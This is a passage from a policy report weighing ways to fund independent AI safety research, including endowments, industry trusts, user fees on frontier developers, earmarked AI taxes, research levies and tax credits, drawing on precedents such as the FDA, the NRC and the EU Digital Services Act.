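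He argues for an endowment because he has seen other arrangements fail. Government bodies are politically fragile, as the renaming and redirection of the US AI Safety Institute showed. Universities can also withdraw support. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although the institute was influential and had outside funding. Bodies that depend on the AI industry for money tend to drift toward statements everyone can accept, and an institute that depends on a single foundation is at risk if that foundation loses interest.

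Wallsten wants frontier developers to provide most of the endowment, with help from one or two foundations. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no right to reclaim their gifts. Trustees would serve staggered terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at once. He argues that the companies would benefit as a group from trustworthy outside analysis, because a preventable disaster could bring harsh regulation on all of them. He also concedes that founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the first trustees and define the mission. Making the gifts irrevocable would not reduce that early influence.

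He lists several objections to his own plan:

- AI regulation may mostly help large companies by making it harder for small ones to compete, so research that encourages it could do harm.
- Controlling AI may require controlling computing in general, which could be impossible or unacceptable.
- Existing models, such as aviation safety bodies, may need only adaptation.
- Several smaller institutions might do better than one.
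- AI may be too diffuse a problem for this kind of research to help with.

Wallsten's main answer is that the institute would waste about $12 million a year if it proved unnecessary, while lacking its ideas when governments need them could cost far more. This is a reasonable argument for funding an inexpensive project with an uncertain benefit, but it would also justify many other such projects.

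These objections all concern the institute, but Wallsten's budget appendix also shows weaknesses in the endowment. The budget comes to $11.6 million a year, which a $250 million endowment would cover only at a payout rate of nearly 5 percent. At 4 percent it would yield $10 million. The appendix also assumes that the institute will run entirely on annual income, with any endowment earnings as a bonus. Wallsten has good reason to be cautious. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, a science center in New Mexico that he takes as a model, hoped for an endowment of $300 million. Forty years later, the center runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and has recurring deficits.

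His figure also can't be used to estimate the cost of technical safety research. He budgets $300,000 a year for computing and data, and $200,000 to $300,000 for each senior scholar, including benefits, which he says is less than industry pays for comparable technical talent. An institute that tested frontier models would need to spend much more on computing, data and staff.

Congress could use the same legal form with public money by giving an independent institute its whole endowment at the start. Natcast was due to receive its $7.4 billion in installments, which made it easy for the Commerce Department to stop paying. An institute that already held its capital would be harder to defund, although a later administration could still challenge the original gift in court. It would also be harder to close if its work was poor. Wallsten wants to revise or abandon his institute if it has influenced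 no decision after five years, but he does not say who would make trustees holding $250 million do so.

### Trusts and foundations that still need donors

Wallsten identifies the trust that funds the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, as the closest existing model for independent funding. Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022. According to the Oversight Board, Meta cannot take this money back, and the trustees can spend it only on the board's work.

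Meta cannot withdraw the money it has already given to the trust, but the trust was never large enough to fund the board permanently. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. A perpetual fund would need $750 million to supply that much at a 4 percent payout rate, and Meta's first two contributions came to $280 million. So the board has had to rely on further gifts from the company it judges, which can decline to give more if it dislikes a ruling. Co-chair Carozza announced the latest gift, a "top-up" that will keep the board running through 2028, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

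A foundation that supports a government agency has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposed that Congress create an independent charity, with its own board, to collect private donations for NIST's work. Congress has since authorized a foundation for NIST. The CDC Foundation, which does this for the federal public health agency, has raised $2.2 billion since 1995.

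A foundation's main advantage for AI safety is flexibility. It could offer fellowships that compete with company salaries, which would help with CAISI's hiring problem, and could pay for a quick evaluation when a new model appears. It could also run large prize competitions for better tests. But most of its money would come from voluntary contributions, so it would last only as long as donors stayed interested, unless some gave enough to build an endowment.

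Donors may also want something in return. The Federation of American Scientists recalls allegations that the National Football League tried to influence who would carry out a brain injury study it was funding through NIH's foundation. Coca-Cola gave money to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. The obvious donors to a NIST foundation would include companies whose models CAISI tests. The proposal would deny donors any say over projects, make them disclose their interests and ban anonymous gifts. These rules are sensible, but staff would still know which companies they hoped would give again next year. A single large gift, paid into an endowment before testing began, would considerably reduce the pressure to please donors.

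### Public funds seeded with AI company stock

AI companies could also contribute stock. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth AI brings, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would likewise seed a public fund with AI company stock. Both proposals are meant to share AI's gains with the public rather than pay for safety research. Research could rely on such a fund only if the law reserved a share of the returns for it, and that share would compete with direct benefits to voters.

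That share could be small. Wallsten put the combined value of the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars in March 2026, so the $2.5 billion needed to produce $100 million a year forever would be around 1 percent of that value or less.

If AI becomes far more powerful and profitable, an endowment of AI stock will grow when safety research is probably most needed. But a crash in AI stocks would cut the research budget even if the models in use were as risky as before. Researchers would also have a conflict of interest, because finding a serious flaw in a company's model could lower the value of their own endowment. The managers could solve most of these problems by selling the stock early and buying a broad mix of investments, but they would give up the extra growth. A tax paid in cash would avoid the conflict from the start.

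## Could fees charged to frontier developers pay for it?

Frontier developers could also pay in cash every year through a user fee, a charge meant to recover a government agency's costs of providing a service or supervising a company. User fees and charges brought in $217.1 billion in fiscal 1997, more than 13 percent of federal revenue, according to GAO's *Federal User Fees* (1998). An agency can base a fee on its costs or on the market value of what it provides, or Congress can set the amount in law.

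Regulators usually base supervision fees on the cost of supervision. The federal energy regulator, for example, charges hydropower operators for the full direct and indirect cost of overseeing them, including work by other agencies. Its notice *Billing Procedures for Annual Charges for the Costs of Other Federal Agencies* justifies this by treating the license to run a dam as a special benefit to the license holder.

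Charging by cost suits model testing, because an agency can count the hours and compute it spends on each company's model. It suits open research much less well. A university study of how models represent deception would help every developer, including foreign ones that paid nothing, and would help the public most of all, so any one company could fairly object to being charged for it.

### The line between a fee and a tax

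Under a 1952 law, federal agencies can charge for services without asking Congress each time. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court limited those charges to the value the payer receives. An agency relying on that law could bill a developer that asked for an evaluation, but it could not bill the whole industry for research that benefits the public. The proceeds would normally go to the Treasury, not the agency.

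Congress can authorize much broader charges if it does so explicitly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld safety fees on pipeline companies and held that Congress may let an agency recover costs that don't directly benefit the payers, whether the law calls the charge a fee or a tax. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, a requirement that telecom companies subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, even though the statute set no rate or dollar limit. So Congress could probably make frontier developers pay for open safety research if it named the purpose and gave the agency some standard for setting the amount.

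Calling the charge a fee rather than a tax doesn't change the majority needed in Congress. Either kind of bill must get past the Senate filibuster or go through reconciliation. Tax bills must start in the House, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990) that this rule does not cover a charge that supports a particular program.

California's Legislature can pass a fee by simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to pass a tax. In 1997 the state's supreme court upheld, as a fee, a charge on companies linked to lead contamination, including paint makers, to fund screening and treatment for children. Voters ruled out most fees of this kind in 2010 by passing Proposition 26, which treats every compulsory state charge as a tax unless it fits a listed exception. The state has to prove that an exception applies.

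The exception most relevant to AI covers the reasonable cost of licenses, permits, investigations, inspections and audits. Each company's share must also fairly reflect the work it causes or the benefit it gets. A fee for auditing a developer's models would probably qualify. A fee for grants to study AI risks in general looks more like the one for the lead program, so it would probably need the two-thirds vote.

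### What the AI proposals would charge

SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, shows how lawmakers write a fee to stay on the right side of that line. As amended in July 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* by Wiener, Roth and colleagues (2024) would have created a state Frontier Model Division that could charge developers no more than "the reasonable costs of administering this section". The bill's official summary accordingly lists the required vote as a majority.

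The fees would have gone into a special fund, but the division could have spent from it "only upon appropriation by the Legislature". Lawmakers would therefore still have voted on the spending each year, even though the money came from developers rather than taxpayers. The fund also would not have paid for research. The bill put CalCompute, the public computing cluster meant for work on safe AI, in a separate section that would take effect only if a state budget funded it.

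Alexander Oldham, a California resident, proposed a more ambitious ballot measure, initiative 25-0034, which he filed in December 2025 and amended in January. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) would have set up an AI safety commission paid for entirely by the companies it regulated, through a California AI Safety Fund. Each company would have paid a registration fee of $250,000, $1 million or $5 million, depending on its revenue from California users, and then a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of that revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million.

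A developer with $3 billion a year in California revenue would pay $5 million to register and owe at most $15 million for the first year, including the registration fee. Once its revenue passed $4 billion, the $20 million maximum would apply, so at $10 billion it would pay 0.2 percent of that revenue. Five developers paying the maximum would provide $100 million a year, the sum Obernolte wanted for CAISI.

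The commission could not have spent that much, at least not on research. The fund was "for exclusive use in administering this Act", and the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) put the likely cost in the tens of millions of dollars a year. It listed registration, reviews of safety plans, investigations, audits and enforcement among the commission's tasks.

Oldham's measure would have been hard to undo. Lawmakers could have amended it by two-thirds votes to further its purposes, but changes that narrowed its coverage or reduced the commission's authority would have needed voter approval. The measure itself would have needed only a simple majority of voters to pass, even if a court later called the assessment a tax. The state cleared it for signature gathering on February 4, 2026. It needed 546,651 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California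 Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, but Oldham withdrew it on February 26 (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*).

Companies could also pool money without a law requiring it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each leading company give 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, since the largest were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose outside assessors and pay them.

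Tying payments to capital spending makes the fund grow with the industry, unlike a fee based on costs. But a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company records most of that cost as an operating expense, so it could train equally powerful models and pay much less. The larger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so a company unhappy with an assessment could stop paying into the fund, even though it could not dismiss the assessor.

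Two other proposals would make payment compulsory but name no rate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the former AI Safety Institute into an independent agency that licenses large training runs, large data centers and applications built on licensed models. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes funding the agency through fees on the companies it regulates and cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model.

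Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private body, funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency, to set safety standards for frontier models. Google compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body could pay market salaries, which would solve CAISI's hiring problem. But it might not produce public research, because developers would give it their audit reports confidentially.

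Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July 2026, and the White House considered one of its own. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the administration's version would be funded. The federal plan then stalled for lack of support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to start a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI had already confirmed that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's income would presumably last as long as its members wanted it to.

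The cost-recovery provision in Obernolte and Trahan's draft is still the closest thing to a federal user fee. Unlike SB 1047, it would not make the spending depend on a yearly vote. If five developers equally split the $28 million the administration requested for CAISI, each would pay $5.6 million.

### How fees have worked for drugs, reactors and platforms

The FDA's drug fees are the best-known precedent. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies that apply to sell new drugs, and the agency committed to meeting review deadlines in return. The charge for a full application was $100,000 in the first year and about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's human drug program.

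Congress also guarded against the problem that hurt the BRAIN Initiative, where lawmakers cut regular funding as the protected money rose. The FDA may collect drug fees only if Congress keeps the agency's regular appropriation above a base level, adjusted for inflation, and the FDA must keep spending a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug review. An AI fee law could easily copy this rule, using CAISI's $10 million as the base.

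Even so, the FDA's fees depend on Congress. Yearly spending bills have to release them, and the authority to collect them expires every five years. The current law runs out at the end of September 2027. Congress has renewed the authority each time, partly because the drug companies want it to. They cannot sell a drug without approval, so slow reviews cost them far more than the fee does.

Frontier developers have no comparable reason to defend a fee for CAISI, because American law does not require them to get CAISI's approval before releasing a model. Licensing of the kind ControlAI proposes would give them that reason, but it would also make the fee much harder to enact.

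The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers even more of its costs. In 1990 Congress told it to collect about 100 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from money from a separate nuclear waste fund. Plant owners complained that they were paying for work that didn't benefit them, such as international activities, and Congress lowered the target in steps to 90 percent by 2005. A law signed in January 2019 restored the target to about 100 percent but excluded a longer list of activities. In recent years the commission has recovered more than four-fifths of its budget of about $940 million by charging roughly $300 an hour for staff time and more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor.

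The exclusions include university research and a grant program for nuclear science and engineering, so general taxpayers pay for both. But the commission uses fees for its own research into topics such as how reactor materials age, because it needs the results to regulate. By analogy, fees on frontier developers could probably pay for CAISI to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities, while grants for basic interpretability research would need another source.

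Nuclear fees do not free the commission from Congress either, which still appropriates the commission's budget every year. Congress counts the fees against the cost, so approving the budget adds little to net spending. *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the president's 2023 budget, says that regulatory fees, including those on nuclear plants, are "conceptually much more similar to taxes because they are compulsory".

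Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission collected about €45 million for 2023 and €58 million for 2024. It divides the cost mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, and Meta has complained that profitable platforms make up the difference. The imaginary developer with $3 billion in California revenue would also pay nothing under this model if it were still losing money.

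Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had set its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The law required a general rule that the European Parliament and member governments could block. The court did not object to the fee itself and kept the bills in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure. An AI fee based on users, revenue or compute would invite the same kind of lawsuit, so legislators would do well to put the formula in the law.

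### Do fee-funded agencies serve the companies that pay?

The usual objection to user fees is that an agency will come to treat the companies that pay it as customers. The FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the drug industry before each renewal of the fee program, and critics say this lets the industry set the terms of its own supervision. The early fee laws also kept the FDA from spending the money on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress began to allow such spending in 2002, and expanded it in 2007 after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks.

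The deadlines may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. After the FDA disputed their data, they published a correction but stood by the main finding. GAO found only a small increase in safety withdrawals, from 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after.

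Faster approval also saved lives. Tomas Philipson, an economist at the University of Chicago, and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. The evidence suggests that deadlines attached to the fees may have hurried some decisions, and that restrictions on the money left drug monitoring short of funds for a decade. It does not show that fees corrupted the FDA. An AI law could charge developers without promising them a decision by a certain date, which would be wise because the pressure to release models quickly is at least as strong as the pressure to release drugs.

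The evidence from nuclear regulation is less clear. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. The commission deferred to industry, but an agency funded by taxpayers could have made the same mistake, and the owner would have owed its annual fee whether or not the commission allowed the delay.

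The danger is greater when a company picks its own examiner. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Because of this case, Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to select and pay assessors. They would also rotate assessors after a set period and protect those who report interference.

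There is experimental evidence for this from Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's pollution regulator, which assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. This is much better evidence than the Enron story, but the economists tested the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much came from the pool alone. A judgment about a model's safety is also harder to check than a smoke measurement.

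Google's plan does not include this safeguard. At first, developers would hire their own auditors and could respond to the findings and propose corrections before a report became final. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects more broadly that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. Even an assessor chosen by a neutral fund would be limited to the questions in the standards.

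*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed defense of an industry-funded body. Thomas would collect the fee from companies that sell computing, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much leverage. The law would set the minimum and maximum fee as shares of compute spending, and a government supervisor would approve the budget. The idea is sensible, but it would dilute the developers' influence less than it seems to, because Google is both a major seller of computing and a frontier developer, and Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

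Thomas also wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as at FINRA, where they hold 12 seats to industry's 10. Such a safeguard can weaken over time. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, reported in November 2026 that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority (*FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). If the report is right, the change would undo a reform that followed a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor.

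*Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. For safety research, this points toward a compulsory fee that a public agency collects and spends. Thomas replies that an expert AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much.

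## Could a tax on computing, AI use or AI profits be reserved for research?

Congress could tax some part of the AI industry and reserve the proceeds for research, which economists call earmarking. A tax suits open safety research better than a user fee because Congress can set it without regard to what each company costs to supervise. Members of Congress introduced several earmarked AI taxes in 2026, but mostly to help workers whose jobs AI might replace.

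### What could Congress tax?

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers options ranging from taxing the water that data centers use to taxing robotaxis. Several bills would tax tokens, the small units of data that a model processes and generates. Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, so OnLabor, a labor-law blog, likens the price of a token to a "wage paid for machine labor".

These are the main candidates for a research fund:

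| Tax base | What the government measures | Who pays | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number or price of AI chips sold | Data center owners, importers | Buy before the tax starts, or install the chips abroad |
| Computing | Electricity used, or operations run in training | Data center operators, developers | Compute abroad, or split up a training run to stay under a threshold |
| Tokens | Number or market value of tokens | Developers, sometimes their customers | Run a downloaded model privately |
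| Training data | Amount of data used in training | Developers | Build on a model that already exists |
| Revenue | Sales of AI products | AI companies | Bundle AI into another product at no extra charge |
| Profits | Income after costs | Profitable companies | Book income abroad |

Tax specialists tend to prefer taxing profits. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues this would capture AI's gains "without undermining US competitiveness". But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and owe no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia do make large profits, and they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A small extra tax on those five could easily raise the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for CAISI, though it would be hard to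 separate their AI profits from the rest.

A tax on "excess" profits would probably start raising money even later, and its receipts are hard to predict. When Congress taxed oil windfalls in 1980, forecasters expected the tax to raise $393 billion over about a decade. Oil prices then fell, and the tax raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988.

Electricity is much easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure, Leddy reports. A data center drawing one gigawatt around the clock would owe about $88 million a year. Six percent of the total would cover Obernolte's $100 million. The tax would also fall on email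 and video streaming, since an electricity meter can't distinguish AI from other computing.

As AI gets cheaper, receipts from an electricity tax would keep growing if demand rose faster than efficiency. Receipts from a chip tax would be more erratic, jumping during a building boom and dropping sharply afterward, because companies would pay the tax when they bought hardware.

Taxes on training would bring in money only when somebody trained a large model. A flat charge per byte of training data would also overcharge medical imaging projects, since medical images take up far more space than text. Taxing the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, would mostly fix this. Suppose this tax came to $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. A skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images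 would then owe 73 cents.

Advocates of slowing AI development have favored this kind of tax, and some have suggested spending part of it on safety research. But developers keep getting the same ability from less data and computing, so revenue could shrink even as models become more capable.

### How falling prices would change the receipts

A token tax can be either a percentage of the tokens' value or a fixed charge per token. Suppose developers sell 2.5 quadrillion tokens in a year at $2 per million, for total sales of $5 billion. Either a 2 percent tax on value or a charge of 4 cents per million tokens would raise $100 million.

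If the price then halves every year, it will be 12.5 cents per million after four years. Yearly receipts at that point depend on how fast use has grown:

| Yearly growth in tokens sold | Tax of 2% of value | Tax of 4 cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $32 million | $506 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| 200% | $506 million | $8.1 billion |

Receipts from a tax on value or revenue hold steady only if use doubles each time the price halves. The fixed charge brings in more whenever use grows, but after four years it would equal 32 percent of the price, up from 2 percent at the start. Companies would fight a tax that heavy. They could also reduce what they owe by redesigning their models to break text into fewer, larger tokens.

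The actual price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster than this. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that models matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. But many customers move to better, more expensive models, so the average price they pay should fall more slowly.

Congress could avoid the guesswork by fixing the amount to be raised and letting the tax rate vary. Regulators already do this with the telecom charge that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, resetting the rate every quarter to cover the program's costs. That rate has climbed above 35 percent because the revenue it applies to has shrunk. A research fund of $100 million would need a far lower rate, unless the tax base nearly disappeared.

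### The Casar and Kelly bills

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, both Democrats, have proposed the two most developed plans for taxing AI companies, apart from Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax payable in company stock.

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. It would tax large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection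 Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA.

If a company sold all its tokens at market price, the 3 percent calculation would always give the higher figure. The token calculation matters when a company gives tokens away or uses them itself. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million under the 3 percent calculation. If it processed tokens worth $20 billion, half of them for free users and its own staff, it would owe $400 million. The higher figure assumes that the tax counts every token processed, as PRIA describes the bill. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers instead to the tokens that companies "sell", which would leave much of the free and internal use untaxed.

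Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another weak point. A company running such a model would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, and it could say that it was using the model to expand instead.

All the receipts would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to create jobs in 17 areas, such as child care, housing and infrastructure, and up to 20 percent of the fund could pay for job training. Leddy lists scientific research among the areas, so a university might win a grant to hire people for AI safety work. But Casar does not mention safety research, and no published account of the bill describes a share reserved for it. The bill authorizes $20 million a year through 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, twice what CAISI gets now.

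The unemployment trigger would also suit safety research badly, because a model could become dangerous, for instance by helping people build weapons, while unemployment was still low. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defends the tax by arguing that it will raise little if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong, which makes sense for a jobs program.

Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on September 24, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI companies' excess profits. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with a $30 billion appropriation and repay it over time. Kelly's office gave no estimate of yearly receipts, and the bill had no co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

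The tax on AI use applies to "computational processing" but defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) noticed. Ten kilobytes is roughly 2,500 tokens of English text. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, the same as about 250,000 tokens. If the tax covers only the finished output, a one-page answer that took hours of computing would count as less than one unit.

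The fund's stated purposes include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". This might cover safety research, but the programs Roll Call describes are paid routes into jobs, support for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. A council with members from labor, higher education and workforce development would oversee the money. Senator Mark Kelly's original 2025 plan would have kept the fund outside the normal appropriations process, according to a news report reproduced in his *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*. The plan discussed safety but gave it much less attention than economic goals, as Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* noted.

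Politics probably explains the omission. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed the bill and praised what it would do for workers. Safety research has no constituency of that size. Its best opportunity for funding may be Ron Wyden's draft tax on data center operators' gross receipts. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, asked the public in August how to use the revenue, though he wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects.

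Thomas suggested a charge on sellers of computing to fund an industry standards body. Among proposals that specifically mention safety work, this is the closest to a reserved tax, but it would pay mainly for standards and testing, not open research.

### Research levies that have lasted

Two older levies show what it takes to sustain this kind of funding. The American one applies to health insurance. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund to pay for studies comparing medical treatments. Insurers, and employers that insure their own staff, pay a yearly charge for each person they cover. The charge began at $1 and now rises with national health spending, reaching $3.47 for plan years that ended between October 2024 and September 2025. Without a yearly vote, four-fifths of the fund goes to an independent nonprofit institute and the rest to the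 federal health department.

The charge expired in 2019, and Congress renewed it that December for ten years and added yearly payments from general revenue, starting at about $275 million. The charge was easy to tolerate because it cost less than $14 a year for a family of four, whose insurance typically cost more than $20,000. Every competitor paid it too, so insurers could pass it on. Insurers could also use the results, and they had seats on the institute's board. Drug companies had seats as well, and the law barred the institute from setting a cost limit above which it would recommend against a treatment. The fund's savings are less secure than its income, as the cancellation proposed in the House's 2027 health bill shows.

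In Australia, farmers and fishers pay levies to 15 rural research corporations, most of which serve a single industry such as grain or wool. The government matches the corporations' research spending dollar for dollar, up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output. An industry that produces A$10 billion a year can therefore get up to A$50 million in public money. The current system dates from 1989.

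Farmers accept the levies partly because few farms are large enough to do their own research, and a farmer who paid for it could not stop the neighbors from copying the results. The government match doubles the value of their money. They also have some control over the rate. Wool growers vote on their levy every three years and can choose zero. In 2018 they cut it from 2 percent of sales to 1.5 percent.

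That control affects what the corporations study. In 2011 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, found that much of the research would probably have gone ahead with less public money. The government rejected the commission's recommendations for a smaller match and for a new body to fund research of wider public value, which individual industries tended to neglect.

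Frontier developers have less reason to accept a levy than either group because they are few and rich, they have their own laboratories, and some of the most useful public research would involve looking for faults in their products. Businesses that buy AI are more like the insurers, because they would benefit from independent comparisons of how safe and reliable models are. A charge of $2 a year on 50 million paid accounts would raise $100 million. The revenue would not fall as tokens got cheaper, although companies could pay less by having employees share accounts.

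### The economists' case for and against earmarking

The economist James Buchanan made the classic case for earmarking in 1963. In an ordinary budget, voters and legislators must accept or reject a bundle of programs, but a reserved tax lets them weigh the cost of one program against what it provides. In 2000, Craig Brett and Michael Keen added a political reason to explain why governments so often earmark environmental taxes. A government may reserve revenue because it doesn't trust its successors to spend the money well, which is essentially the argument for protecting safety research.

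The main objection to reserving a tax for research is that its revenue isn't tied to how much research is worth doing. If AI sales tripled, a fund that received a fixed share of them would have three times as much money, whether or not it could find good projects. If sales collapsed, the fund would have to cut staff, much as an endowment of AI stock would after a crash. Reserved money can also displace ordinary funding, as it did at the BRAIN Initiative. And if a tax meant to discourage an activity succeeds, the research budget falls.

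Congress could answer the first objection by giving research a fixed sum instead of a share. The first $100 million of an AI tax each year, adjusted for inflation, could go to safety research and the rest to workers. In the token example above, the 2 percent tax would raise less than that in the fourth year only if use grew by less than 100 percent a year. Unions would also have a reason to defend the tax, and they could do so far better than safety researchers could alone.

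According to Leddy, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a special tax on AI would slow its adoption and might not raise enough to help much with the national debt. They would rather reform the taxation of capital in general. Their criticism matters less for a research fund, because a tiny rate would raise $100 million. The economic harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so halving the rate cuts the harm by about three-quarters.

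### A tax credit for companies' own research

Congress could instead cut taxes for companies that do more safety research themselves. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for such research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on it than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions for security, and keep an up-to-date public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The credit would last ten years.

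Tax credits can be very durable because they don't need a yearly appropriation. Congress created the general research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, renewed it many times and made it permanent in 2015. But a credit has no immediate value to a company that owes no tax, and according to Ramzanali, three leading developers owe none. They would benefit now only if the government paid them the unused credit in cash.

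The rule about exceeding last year's spending also needs revision. If a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million, a credit on the whole amount is worth $30 million, but a credit on the increase alone is worth $5 million. Crediting the whole amount would pay generously for research that the company was going to do anyway. Crediting only the increase would weaken the incentive, because each increase would make the next year's credit harder to earn. The original research credit had a similar flaw, and Congress changed the formula in 1989.

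Companies might also relabel ordinary work as safety research. Zhao Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that relabeling accounted for about a quarter of the extra research spending that Chinese firms reported in response to a tax break. ARI's definition would make relabeling fairly easy, since it covers eight areas, including data privacy and human-AI collaboration.

Even genuine research under the credit would not be independent. ARI recalls that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing to a new safety team, which it disbanded less than a year later. A credit would have made the team cheaper to keep, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to keep it.

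## What has become of CalCompute and other state computing programs?

A government can also support research in kind, by letting researchers use computers it has paid for. For AI safety this can matter as much as cash, because a grant that covers a researcher's salary may be far too small to pay for the compute as well.

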